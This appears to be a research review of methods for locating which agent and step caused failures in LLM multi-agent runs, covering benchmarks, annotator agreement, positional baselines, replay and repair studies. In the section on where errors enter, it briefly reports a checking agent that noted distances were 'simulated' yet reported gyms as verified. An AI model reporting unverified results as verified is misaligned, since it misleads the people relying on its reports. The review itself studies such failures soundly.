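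Combining the two procedures raised step accuracy on the Magentic-One runs slightly, from 7.9% to 12.3%. The judge first named an agent from the whole trace and then examined only that agent's steps, which took 1.7 times as many tokens as judging step by step. All three procedures correctly identified which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures overall. A developer could therefore use even unreliable answers about single runs to decide which agent to work on first.

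Newer models do much better on the same dataset. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. The models identified the exact step in 43 to 52% of the short runs and 25 to 39% of the long ones. The percentages imply that the test included only 28 long runs, so the ranking of the models on those runs is unreliable.

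The internal activations of small open models contain more information about the failing step than the models' answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The classifier found the step in 47.6% of the short runs, while the model itself, when prompted, named it in at most 14.3%. Part of the gap may exist because only the classifier had learned from labelled examples.

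### Checking each step against the rules

AgentRx gives the judge evidence before asking it to locate the failure. A language model first writes constraints based on the tool definitions and any company policy, then adds more as the run unfolds, based on the task and what has happened so far. Each constraint specifies when it applies and what must be true. Code checks constraints that can be tested exactly, such as whether two values are equal, and a language model checks those that need interpretation.

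For the refund, one constraint might be that any customer record the agent opens must have the same email address as the request. That check would fail at step 3, and AgentRx would log the violation with both addresses as evidence. A check on payments would fail at step 6. The judge then reads the trace and the log and picks the first violation that explains the failure. It can overrule the log, because some constraints are wrong.

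Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx with GPT-5. On 39 failed retail runs from τ-bench, the violation log raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7%, a gain of about five runs. On the 44 Magentic-One runs, the judge alone reached 32.6% and the best setting reached 36.4%. On Flash, the incident-handling system, the judge alone reached 80.2%, probably because half of the runs had three steps or fewer. A checklist of failure types, without the violation log, gave the best Flash result, 82.5%.

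Of these three settings, only τ-bench has a written policy, and it also had by far the largest gain. That suggests the method suits companies with explicit rules, although the samples are small. A version that writes all its constraints in one go cost $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

A real violation can still mislead the judge if it is only a consequence of the original mistake. In one Magentic-One run, the lead agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and based its plan on the missing file. AgentRx attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51, long after the decisive step.

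### Following an error through the run

Bi and colleagues' system, AgentScope, first summarises the agent's trace as a graph that states each step's purpose, action and result and links it to the steps it depends on. Separate checks then look for ten types of failure, such as an action that does not fit the purpose of the step before it. AgentScope keeps every suspected failure until the end, when a judge chooses the one that best explains the outcome.

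To test AgentScope, Bi and colleagues planted faults in successful runs and kept 303 that then failed, a dataset they call AgentErrata. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, AgentScope found the exact step where the failure began in 28 to 31% of these runs. A plain judge given the whole trace and a list of failure types found it in 2 to 4%.

The comparison favours AgentScope, because the researchers planted the same ten types of fault that its checks look for. On Who&When, AgentScope with GPT-5.1 did about as well as judging step by step, and both scored 25.4% on the short runs when neither was given the correct answer to the task. Bi and colleagues attribute this partly to the labels, which generally mark the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the failure with the greatest effect, which often comes later in the same chain of errors. The analysis can also be slow, taking 25 seconds for a four-step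 trace and about 12 minutes for a 120-step one.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph, but uses it to record which steps supplied information to later ones. In one run, a web agent retrieved a complete table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, an assistant used the table to compare two rankings but left out the film *Demon Slayer*. The answer at step 19 was therefore five shared films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong count back through the graph to step 16, which the annotators had also identified as the step where the failure began.

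Deng and colleagues compared eight methods on the same runs with the same models. The table shows step accuracy for five of the methods with the model GLM-5.2.

| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace at once | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Repeated halving | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

In these results, scores depend more on the dataset than on the method. The simplest procedure scores 52 points higher on Who&When Pro than on Who&When, while switching from it to DeFA on Who&When adds 35 points. AgentRx scores well above the basic procedures on Who&When but has no advantage over them on Who&When Pro.

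The datasets differ mainly in where their failures come from. Who&When Pro was built by inserting one error into each successful run and keeping only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026), so no annotator has to judge where each failure began. But an inserted error can stand out for reasons unrelated to the task. In one part of a dataset that *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined, always choosing the last step with written reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

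### Narrowing the trace before diagnosis

The methods described so far use a large model to read the trace, often many times. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small ranking program on failed runs with labelled steps. During training, the program compares the faulty step in each run with the other steps, using words and word fragments such as tool names and error codes. It then scores every step in a new trace and selects the one with the highest score. A second program identifies the type of error from that step alone.

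Narrowing the text that the second program read improved the diagnosis. On Who&When Pro, RecordRoute got the agent, step and type of error all correct in 77.5% of runs, compared with 69.3% when the second program read the whole trace. The rest of a trace contains the consequences of the error, which can look like errors of other types. A full diagnosis typically took about nine milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

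RecordRoute's step accuracy was 90.9% on Who&When Pro but only 27.1% on 218 natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. Its step accuracy was 37.5% on 126 Who&When runs in *CatchBench* (2026), a test of how well methods detect and locate agent failures. When Duan and colleagues masked the content words in Who&When Pro and removed the task descriptions, RecordRoute still located 86.8% of the errors. It could not have checked the facts without that information, so it was probably recognising how inserted errors are worded.

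RecordRoute may be more useful for shortlisting steps. On the CatchBench runs, its three highest-scoring steps included the labelled one 77.8% of the time, so a reviewer could start with those three.

### Learning without labelled steps

Labelling failed steps is expensive, but most companies can easily collect successful runs. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a method called OAT on about 100 successful runs of Qwen3.5-27B on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. OAT represents each step by the model's internal activations and learns how these normally change over a successful run. In a failed run, it predicts the activations at each step and flags the steps where the actual activations differ most from the predicted ones.

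OAT flags a set of steps instead of a single decisive one. Yeh and colleagues argue that long tasks often fail because of several mistakes together, and that annotators can't easily check whether correcting one of them would have saved the run. They measured performance with F1, which penalises both missed steps and false alarms. On 88 failed MCP-Atlas runs, OAT scored 0.44, GPT-4o 0.21 and GPT-5 0.18. Choosing one step at random scored 0.26, and a standard method for detecting unusual data scored 0.41, only slightly less than OAT.

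A method that looks for unusual behaviour can also flag correct steps and miss wrong ones. It could easily miss the mistake in the refund run, because every tool call there resembles one from a correct refund. Only the mismatch between two email addresses reveals the mistake.

Failed runs can also be useful without labelled steps. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, start from the problem that later steps often look worse than the original mistake. A plausible but wrong click, for example, may lead to a series of obvious errors and retries. Their method, SOAP, first scores how suspicious each step looks by itself. It then raises the score of any step that suspicious later steps depend on:

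new score = own score + γ × average score of the later steps that depend on it

The average gives more weight to steps that depend more strongly on the earlier one. The setting γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 1, and steps 3 and 6 of the refund have scores of 2 and 3. If the steps that depend on step 3 average 2.5 and those that depend on step 6 average 1, step 3's score rises to 4.5 and step 6's to 4, so the method correctly selects step 3.

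With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs and 34.5% of the long ones. OAT, which was not designed to name a single step, reached 16.7% and 10.1%. SOAP needs some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tuned its settings on a labelled fifth of each dataset that they had set aside.

### What the trace has to contain

All of these methods depend on what the traces record. The Who&When traces contain what each agent wrote, but not the full input it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this omission makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of cases. To measure how much the missing information helps, they built TraceElephant, a set of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. Its traces include each agent's instructions, the history it could see and the results of its tool calls.

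| What the judge could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The judge in this test could search the trace and open individual entries. Missing inputs reduced step accuracy more than agent accuracy, because identifying the step where a failure began depends on what the agent knew at that moment. In the refund run, a log of outputs would show that the agent opened record 2087 but not whether the search had returned the email addresses, so a developer could not tell whether the agent had ignored them or never received them.

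Most decisive steps went undiscovered even when the full trace was available. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One runs, where step accuracy was 8% for mistakes in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. An early planning error may have no visible effect until much later, while a late one often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which parts of a trace let a judge distinguish the origin of a failure from its symptom. Its software generates simple workflows in which an agent must update one ticket, document or order. In the faulty runs, one component passes on a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so it has no effect until a later step uses it to look up a record. The update then succeeds on the wrong record, much like the $12 refund, and a final check detects the error.

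With full traces, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the origin in 97.2% of the faulty runs. Zhu and Pu then limited the trace to generic fields that fit the OpenTelemetry conventions, such as operation names, statuses and links between steps. All five models still recognised almost every failed run, but none found the origin in more than 0.5% of cases. About 99% of their answers named the update to the wrong record, which was only the symptom. A company with such logs would know that a refund had gone wrong, but would probably investigate the payment step instead of the step where the failure began.

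The most important field was the content of each decision, meaning which reference a component had chosen. When only this field was removed from the trace, step accuracy was zero for every model. The test's design partly explains this result. The faulty runs come in pairs that differ only in where the error began, and hiding the decision makes the two traces identical, so any fixed answer could be right for at most one run in each pair. The models scored below that limit because they nearly always chose the later step that used the wrong reference.

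The scores are also high partly because the workflows are simple. When Zhu and Pu gave the same five models traces from TraceElephant, the models found the labelled step in only 10 to 24% of cases, and in none when the content was removed.

If a trace fits two origins equally well, the correct answer is that the evidence is insufficient. Zhu and Pu tested whether models would recognize this, using pairs of detailed but identical traces whose errors had begun at different steps. They told the models to decline if they could not identify a single origin. In another test, the models first had to try to rule out the alternatives.

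| Model | Origin found with full trace | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers after ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 33.8% | 100% | 100% |

When the identical traces contained very little information, no model named an origin. The models gave unsupported answers only when the traces were detailed, even though none of the detail could show where the failure began. The more cautious instructions also led GPT-5.6 Sol to decline to answer more of the cases that did have a clear origin, 34% compared with 24% under the ordinary instructions.

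## How far can a located step be trusted?

Step accuracy measures how often a method picks the labelled step, so it depends on how good the labels are. People can disagree about where a run went wrong, and a method can sometimes pick the labelled step without identifying why the run failed. In some runs, there may be no single step that caused the failure.

### Do people choose the same step?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a set of 289 failed runs by teams of agents. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by just one.

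The researchers explain that experts disagree about how the agents should have done the task. One may expect an agent to start by searching the web, while another accepts starting with code. In the refund run, a strict reviewer might mark the search by name at step 2 as an error, as well as the choice of record at step 3.

Disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked to mark. MP-Bench's experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they might agree on the worst mistake and still differ on the lesser ones. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), three annotators marked every error in 50 failed runs, and their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.54. When annotators had to choose the one step responsible for the failure in each of 400 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, kappa was 0.91. The two sets of runs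 came from different benchmarks, so the change in task may not explain the whole difference.

Annotators agreed less on software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, even about which single step was responsible. Qi and colleagues started with 110 traces and dropped 24 in which no two annotators had chosen the same step. On the remaining 86, kappa was 0.67, and two annotators chose the same step 66.7% of the time. Including the dropped traces lowers the second figure to about 52%.

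The customer-service runs are easier to label, partly because they average 29 steps, compared with 120 for the software runs. They also have a written policy and a required final database state, so annotators can check an action against a rule. A programmer can often fix a bug in several reasonable ways, so annotators of the software runs have more room to disagree about where the agent went wrong.

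Long runs also contain more mistakes to choose from. In the 50 runs where annotators marked every error, they found an average of 7.6 per run. The agent later repaired 62% of the errors that were not responsible for the failure. Annotators therefore have to follow each error forward to see whether it mattered, and they agreed even less on that question, with a kappa of 0.38.

Qi and colleagues' annotators could see which database requirements or software tests had failed and which steps three language models had suggested. A developer investigating a live failure may not have this help. Seeing the same suggestions could also have pushed the annotators towards the same answer. But they did not simply copy any one model, since each model's choice matched the final label in 53 to 77% of the customer-service runs and 31 to 56% of the software runs.

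Other studies have found fairly high agreement. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.78 for the earliest decisive step in coding runs. In *CUADebug* (2026), which covers computer-use agents, annotators chose exactly the same step 85.8% of the time before discussing their differences. They had been briefed on how to tell a final symptom from the mistake behind it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports kappas of 0.78 to 0.94 for its main labels on coding runs, but its annotators reviewed drafts by Claude Opus 4.6, so they too began from a shared suggestion.

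Many datasets don't have a second annotation for every trace. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,041 long traces, 747 of which have only one annotation. We don't know how many of those labels a second annotator would have disputed, and a method gets no credit for identifying a different but defensible step.

In and colleagues conclude that models scored poorly in earlier tests because those tests accepted only one correct step. They had each model diagnose a run three times, ranked the steps by how often the model chose them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. The models clearly found steps that the experts cared about, but this measure gives partial credit, so the results don't show that the models could have named a single agreed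 step.

Disputed labels explain some of the low scores, but models also miss mistakes that people agree on. In Qi and colleagues' results for customer-service runs, where annotators almost always agreed, the best of seven models identified the right step only 52.5% of the time.

### High scores without a diagnosis

Suppose a dataset has 100 failed runs and the labelled step is the last one in 80 of them. A developer who always picked the last step would score 80% without reading any traces. A judge that scores 75% does worse than this rule, and one that scores 85% gains only five points from reading the traces. Such a rule is called a positional baseline, and two studies from October 2026 show how much difference it makes.

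In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) generated failed τ-bench runs with several older open models. On three sets of runs by Llama 3.1 models, always choosing the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. GPT-4o, which read the traces, did worse on all three.

These high scores come largely from how Naagarajan and Streif defined the label. In most of these failures the agent gave up without doing anything harmful, often by handing the customer to a human. The researchers labelled the point where it gave up, which is normally at or near the end of the run. In 14 of the 34 failed runs in one airline set, the agent took only one step, so the only possible answer was correct.

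The judges often used a different definition of the decisive step from the one they were scored against. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, tended to score badly until the researchers told it that giving up counted as the decisive step. Its accuracy then rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its apparent failure came from this difference in definitions, although it still scored below the rule.

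Positional baselines are much weaker on Who&When, the dataset of failed team runs behind much of this research. Always choosing the first step scores 16% on the short runs, and always choosing the last scores 12% on the long ones. Zhang and colleagues' best original result on the long runs was lower still, at about 9%. But six of the ten published results that Naagarajan and Streif checked beat the baseline by more than chance would explain, so some methods do use information from the trace. The best result reached 52% on the short runs.

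The second study, *Auditing Failure Attribution*, explains the 99.7% result mentioned earlier, which comes from 311 Who&When Pro runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. The dataset's builders planted each error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, then let the run continue. The steps after the error had no written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of the 311 runs. GPT-4.1 read the full traces and found the error in 58.8% of the runs.

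The shortcut is specific to those runs. In ALFAgent's traces the error is almost never in the last two steps, whereas a rule that picks one of those two steps for each agent system is right in 51.4% of all 6,257 text traces in Who&When Pro. The wording is a third giveaway. A simple classifier that scored each step's reasoning on its own found every error in the ALFAgent runs and 95.2% of those in runs by smolagents, another agent system. A high score on these runs therefore doesn't require comparing steps. This doesn't prove that the classifier only recognised signs of the planting, because some planted errors may be obvious from their own text.

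Judges trained on such labels can learn the shortcut instead of how to find errors. After training on ALFAgent runs, two small Qwen models found at least 99.7% of the errors. The researchers then removed the shortcut by adding plausible reasoning after each error, without moving the error itself. The trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no such training, fell by 4 and 9 points.

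A company cares about failures that its agents produce by themselves, and planted errors can give a misleading ranking of methods for finding them. The researchers compared GPT-4.1 with a word classifier that saw only one step at a time, using 163 failures from a dataset called AFTraj:

| Method | Planted errors | Natural failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
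| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The overall scores are identical, but GPT-4.1 is far better on natural failures. The type of work may account for part of the gap, because all the coding failures in this test were planted.

An attribution score means little without the positional baselines, which anyone with a labelled dataset can calculate in minutes from only the length of each run and the position of its label.

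### Changing a step and running it again

Replay tests a suspected step directly. A developer restores the records to their state just before the step, replaces the agent's action, and lets the agent finish. This requires a copy of the system in which payments and emails have no real effect.

One new run isn't enough, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The developer therefore repeats the test several times with the new action and several times with the original one:

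effect of the change = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In the refund example, suppose the developer restarts the agent from step 3 five times with record 1041 opened instead of 2087, and it pays the right customer every time. When the developer restarts it five times with the original choice, the agent detects the mismatched email address and corrects the error in one run. Opening record 1041 therefore raises the success rate from 20% to 100%. This difference of 80 percentage points is good evidence that the choice of record mattered.

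So few runs can still give a misleading result by chance. If the agent succeeds half the time with or without a change, its measured success rate will still rise by 40 percentage points or more in about 17% of such tests. A developer who tries many steps and keeps the best result will often find an apparent cause by luck.

When a run contains several mistakes, correcting only one may not make it succeed. Suppose the refund agent, besides opening the wrong record, would also have paid $20 instead of $12. The run would still fail if only one of these mistakes were corrected. The definition from Zhang and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that everything after the correction goes right, but a real agent may still make the second mistake.

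Runs with several mistakes are common. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one annotated error in 81.1% of the 143 traces in TRAIL, a dataset of research and coding runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such runs with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over different combinations of changed steps. If a run succeeds only when two mistakes are both corrected, the method assigns half of the effect to each. It has passed tests on artificial examples with known answers.

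If an agent succeeds when replayed from a corrected step, that doesn't prove the step was the only cause of the original failure. TrajAudit's annotators checked their labels this way, correcting the chosen step and resuming the agent from there. The paper treats the results as support for the claim that the step lay on a path to the failure, and accepts that other steps may also lie on such a path.

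### Failures with no point of no return

Naagarajan and Streif applied a stricter form of replay to 596 failed τ-bench runs by Llama 3.1 8B. Without rerunning the model, they checked after each step whether correct database changes from that point could still produce the required final state. They counted a step as decisive if it made this impossible. Only 66 of the failures, or 11.1%, had such a step.

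In the other 530 runs, the goal was still within reach when the agent stopped. Those failures still had causes, but not necessarily ones that changed the database. An agent may give up, for example, because it misread a policy ten steps earlier. Choosing a record doesn't change the database either, so in the refund run this test would select step 6, when the money goes to the wrong account, instead of step 3, when the agent chooses the record.

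The 11.1% is also specific to one small, old model that usually gave up, and an agent that acts more often has more chances to do something it can't undo. The share was 36.4% on that model's airline tasks and 2.3% on its retail tasks. For GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, it was 63.3% of 60 retail failures and 87.4% of 199 telecom failures. For a coding agent, it was 7.6% if the repaired program had to pass its tests, but 52.4% if the correct repair only had to be still possible to apply.

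Where such a step existed, it was usually far from the end of the run. In the 38 runs that Naagarajan and Streif used for this comparison, the best rule for picking the step by its position scored 44.2%, about the same as the 42.5% expected from random guessing in such short runs.

### ReplayRCA: scoring a diagnosis by its results

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses replay to grade diagnoses without labels. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. A program checks the final records and required emails.

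The test contains 62 failed runs by small models, with an average of 66 steps. A second model reads the whole trace and is told that the run failed, but not why. It must name one step and one replacement action. The software restores the shop to that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, five times. It also runs the agent five times with its original action, and subtracts that success rate from the rate with the new action. The diagnosing model can't pass instructions to the agent, because the software removes or shortens any free text in the replacement action.

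The best of the 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest, Claude Haiku 5.5, raised it by 32.3. With only 62 failures, none of the differences between models is statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The four Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and at that setting Haiku raised the success rate by 47.4 points.

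Subtracting the second success rate matters because the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when the software restarted it from a random step with its original action. Without this comparison, a diagnosis would have received credit for successes it did not cause.

In one 44-step run, the agent had calculated a customer's late-delivery refunds, but the checker found that its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different repairs:

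| Proposed change | Models | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a certain order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

A change at either of two steps rescued the run in most attempts, so a rescue doesn't show where the failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy or correcting the payment may rescue the run. The later correction can be more reliable, because it leaves the agent fewer chances to go wrong again. But a developer who wants to stop the next agent from making the same mistake needs to know that this one skipped the policy at step 5.

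Agreement with other models is a poor guide to whether a diagnosis works. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step in 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at rescuing runs. Canale and Soulis also forced GPT-6.1 Sol to always choose the last step, which cut its gain from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

A model's diagnosis of a failure can also change when it is asked again. When given the same prompt twice, GPT-6 Luna chose the same step on only 74% of the failures, although its two overall scores were close. The answer a developer gets for one run can therefore be less stable than the overall scores suggest.

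A model that can find a mistake afterwards may still fail to catch it in time. In a second test, models watched a run as it happened and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol's gain on the same failures dropped to 30.6 points. It often intervened early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference in gain between the two.

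Canale and Soulis deliberately chose failures that happened repeatedly. An agent had to fail at least two of three attempts at the task and succeed in no more than one of five restarts from its first irreversible action. They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but found only three repeated failures in 210 attempts, and the agent succeeded in 60 to 80% of restarts from those. Replay can locate little when failures depend that much on chance. The results also come from one simulated shop, and a single model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

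### Where errors enter

A step can be a good place for a repair even if the trouble started much earlier. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (November 2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues looked at 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When, for the earliest fault whose effects reached the final failure. Half of these faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. Most were either poor decisions made with adequate information or invented facts.

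In 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, this origin was the step that human annotators had labelled decisive. In 37 it came earlier, typically by three steps, often because a plan contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. In the other 11 it came later. In most of those runs, the agents had repaired an earlier mistake but left a separate one uncorrected. A second, independent fault contributed to the failure in 34 of the 95 runs.

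In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence against the wrong belief before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Claude produced all these labels, and Wang and colleagues have no figures for how often humans agree with them. The Who&When labels offer some support, since they are within one step of Claude's in 59% of the runs. The exact percentages are still uncertain, especially for the kind of fault, which the researchers found hardest to define.

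Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 Who&When traces, a check that doesn't depend on any annotator's judgement, and found that 26 of the 58 long Magentic-One runs had ended in the same crash. The model provider's content filter rejected a request from the lead agent, and the rejection stopped the team. In 25 of these runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

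Human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead agent in 21 of those 25 runs, usually the one that browses the web. That agent may well have made a mistake earlier, but correcting it might not have prevented the crash. A method that names the web agent on such a run is scored as correct for agent accuracy, but a developer who acts on that result could leave the fault in the scaffold unfixed.

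## Which repairs have worked, in tests and in deployed systems?

Once developers know where a run went wrong, they can change the prompt, the tools or the order of the work and run the agent again. As with replay, a success afterwards may be luck. If the refund agent picks the right Maria Lopez in 75% of its runs, three reruns with no changes after a failure would include at least one success about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). A change that had no effect would therefore look like a very effective repair if one success in three reruns counted as a fix.

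A repair therefore has to beat plain reruns at the same cost. It also should not make the agent fail tasks it could already do. Most of the studies below check only one of these.

### Repair or luck?

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly compared repairs with plain reruns. They ran three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 200 web tasks, and 536 of the 600 runs failed. They then tried six ways to turn each failure into a success.

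| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Rerun after reflecting on the earlier answer | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| General instruction at the last step | 1 | 1.3% |
| General instruction at a random step | 1 | 3.7% |
| Specific instruction at a suspicious step | 1 | 20.1% |

Reflection and criticism did no better than starting again. But this was a weak test of feedback, because the system saw only its earlier answer, not the trace, and the critic gave the same advice for every task, essentially to check assumptions and evidence.

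A rerun can also fail after the original run succeeded. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 had at least one failed repeat.

An accepted answer may leave the fault in place. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages the system extracted did not contain the weather records. A plain rerun produced an answer of 30%, which the grader accepted even though the response stated that it relied on general historical patterns. The two feedback methods produced responses stating that the rate could not be determined, and these got no credit.

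The most successful method checks each step for problems. Fixed rules flag a step if it breaks a requirement, repeats earlier work without progress, leaves an error unresolved, or contradicts the plan or the result. A language model then confirms or rejects the flag. If the model confirms it, the software replays the recorded run up to that step, adds an instruction describing the symptom and the evidence, and lets the system continue. This method repaired 108 failures, compared with 37 for plain reruns.

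The method chose a better step and also gave better instructions, so the results don't show which mattered. Its single intervention used more recorded model calls in total than the plain reruns (1,328 versus 1,021), but it made more than twice as many repairs per call.

The number of calls recorded for plain reruns is also suspiciously low. Three attempts at every unrepaired failure would come to about 1,500 reruns, more than the number of calls recorded. Either the count is incomplete or many reruns ended before they had properly started. If many did end that early, the 6.9% baseline is too low.

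Luan and colleagues tested the method only on failed runs, and it flagged a suspicious step in each of the 536. In live use it would also monitor runs that were going well, and nobody knows how many of those it would interrupt and spoil.

### What MAST's repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues used their taxonomy, MAST, to choose repairs for two systems. In one of them, ChatDev, agents play the staff of a software company. Its traces showed the product officer ending discussions with the chief executive too early. The researchers first rewrote the prompts so that only the more senior agent could end a conversation and reviewers looked for unusual cases. In a separate repair, they changed the system's structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer confirmed that it satisfied every review.

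The other system, built with AG2, solves maths problems. Its new prompt added a verification section, and its new structure divided the work between a solver, a programmer and a verifier.

| Test | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 small programs | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short coding exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 maths problems | 84.8% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
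| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 maths problems | 84.3% | 89.0% | 88.8% |

The new structure raised the success rate from 25.0% to 40.6%, so the 15.6% gain mentioned earlier is in percentage points. The gain from the new prompts was 9.4 points. On 32 programs, these gains are five and three more successes, respectively. A gain of up to 53% from structural changes is sometimes quoted beside these figures, but it matches no result in the table, either in percentage points or relative to the original score.

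The ChatDev test did not include plain reruns for comparison. This matters most for the new structure, which lets the system revise the same program several times. Some of the five extra successes may have come from the additional attempts.

The maths results are more reliable because the researchers repeated each test six times. New prompts raised the scores of both GPT-4 and GPT-4o by about five points. The new structure helped GPT-4o about as much, but GPT-4's gain was small and could easily be due to chance. A repair that works with one model may therefore do little for another, and both of these models are now old.

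### Repairs need the cause as well as the location

*Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform-Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how failures begin, spread and respond to repair. Its dataset, AgentFail, contains 307 failures from ten workflows on Dify and Coze, two platforms where developers build agent systems by linking ready-made blocks. A block might query a model, search documents, test a condition or run code. The workflows wrote and repaired software, answered questions about products, planned trips and researched markets.

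Annotators identified the block that was the decisive step in each failure. More than half of the failures began in blocks that run a model or an agent. Blocks that control the order of work were the second most common source, and document searches were the third.

In 68% of the failures, the problem became visible in the block where it began. In the others it spread, sometimes across more than 40% of the workflow. One travel assistant produced a plan that ignored the user's time limit. The developer had to trace the error back through seven blocks to the planning agent, whose prompt did not tell it to consider such limits when dividing up the task.

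In AgentFail, the most common root causes were gaps in the model's knowledge or reasoning and poorly written prompts. Structural causes, such as missing checks on a block's input or badly arranged dependencies, were less common, and network or service problems were rarest. But failures of outside tools and services were the largest group in the GitHub reports that Li and colleagues analysed. The results probably differ because 293 of AgentFail's 307 failures occurred in the researchers' own test runs.

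Ma and colleagues then had a team of four agents repair the workflows, varying how much information the team received. After each repair, they also reran the tests that had passed before.

| Information given to the repair team | Failures repaired | Passing tests that then failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither location nor cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Location | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| Location and cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

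Repairing without a diagnosis fixed about 50 of the 307 failures but broke about 150 (13.9%) of the 1,080 passing tests. Given both the location and the cause of each failure, the team fixed about 205 failures and broke about 30 passing tests.

Ma and colleagues report no comparison with plain reruns, and the repair team could try more than once. But chance would have helped in all three settings, so it can't easily explain the rise from 16.3% to 66.8%. Some of the passing tests would also have failed on a second run without any repair, but that should have affected all three settings too, so chance probably accounts for no more than about 3 points of the 13.9%.

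The 66.8% figure depends on a good diagnosis, which is hard to automate. The researchers' tool found the faulty block in 46.3% of cases by reading the trace, and in 65.8% when it also corrected suspected blocks and reran the workflow. Even when a model was given the fault's location and a list of possible causes, it named the right cause only 45.6% of the time.

The team could often fix badly formatted replies by adding a format check, whatever diagnostic information it had. Faults in control logic, dependencies or the division of tasks took more attempts to fix and more often remained unfixed. Missing input checks were an exception because they are simple to add.

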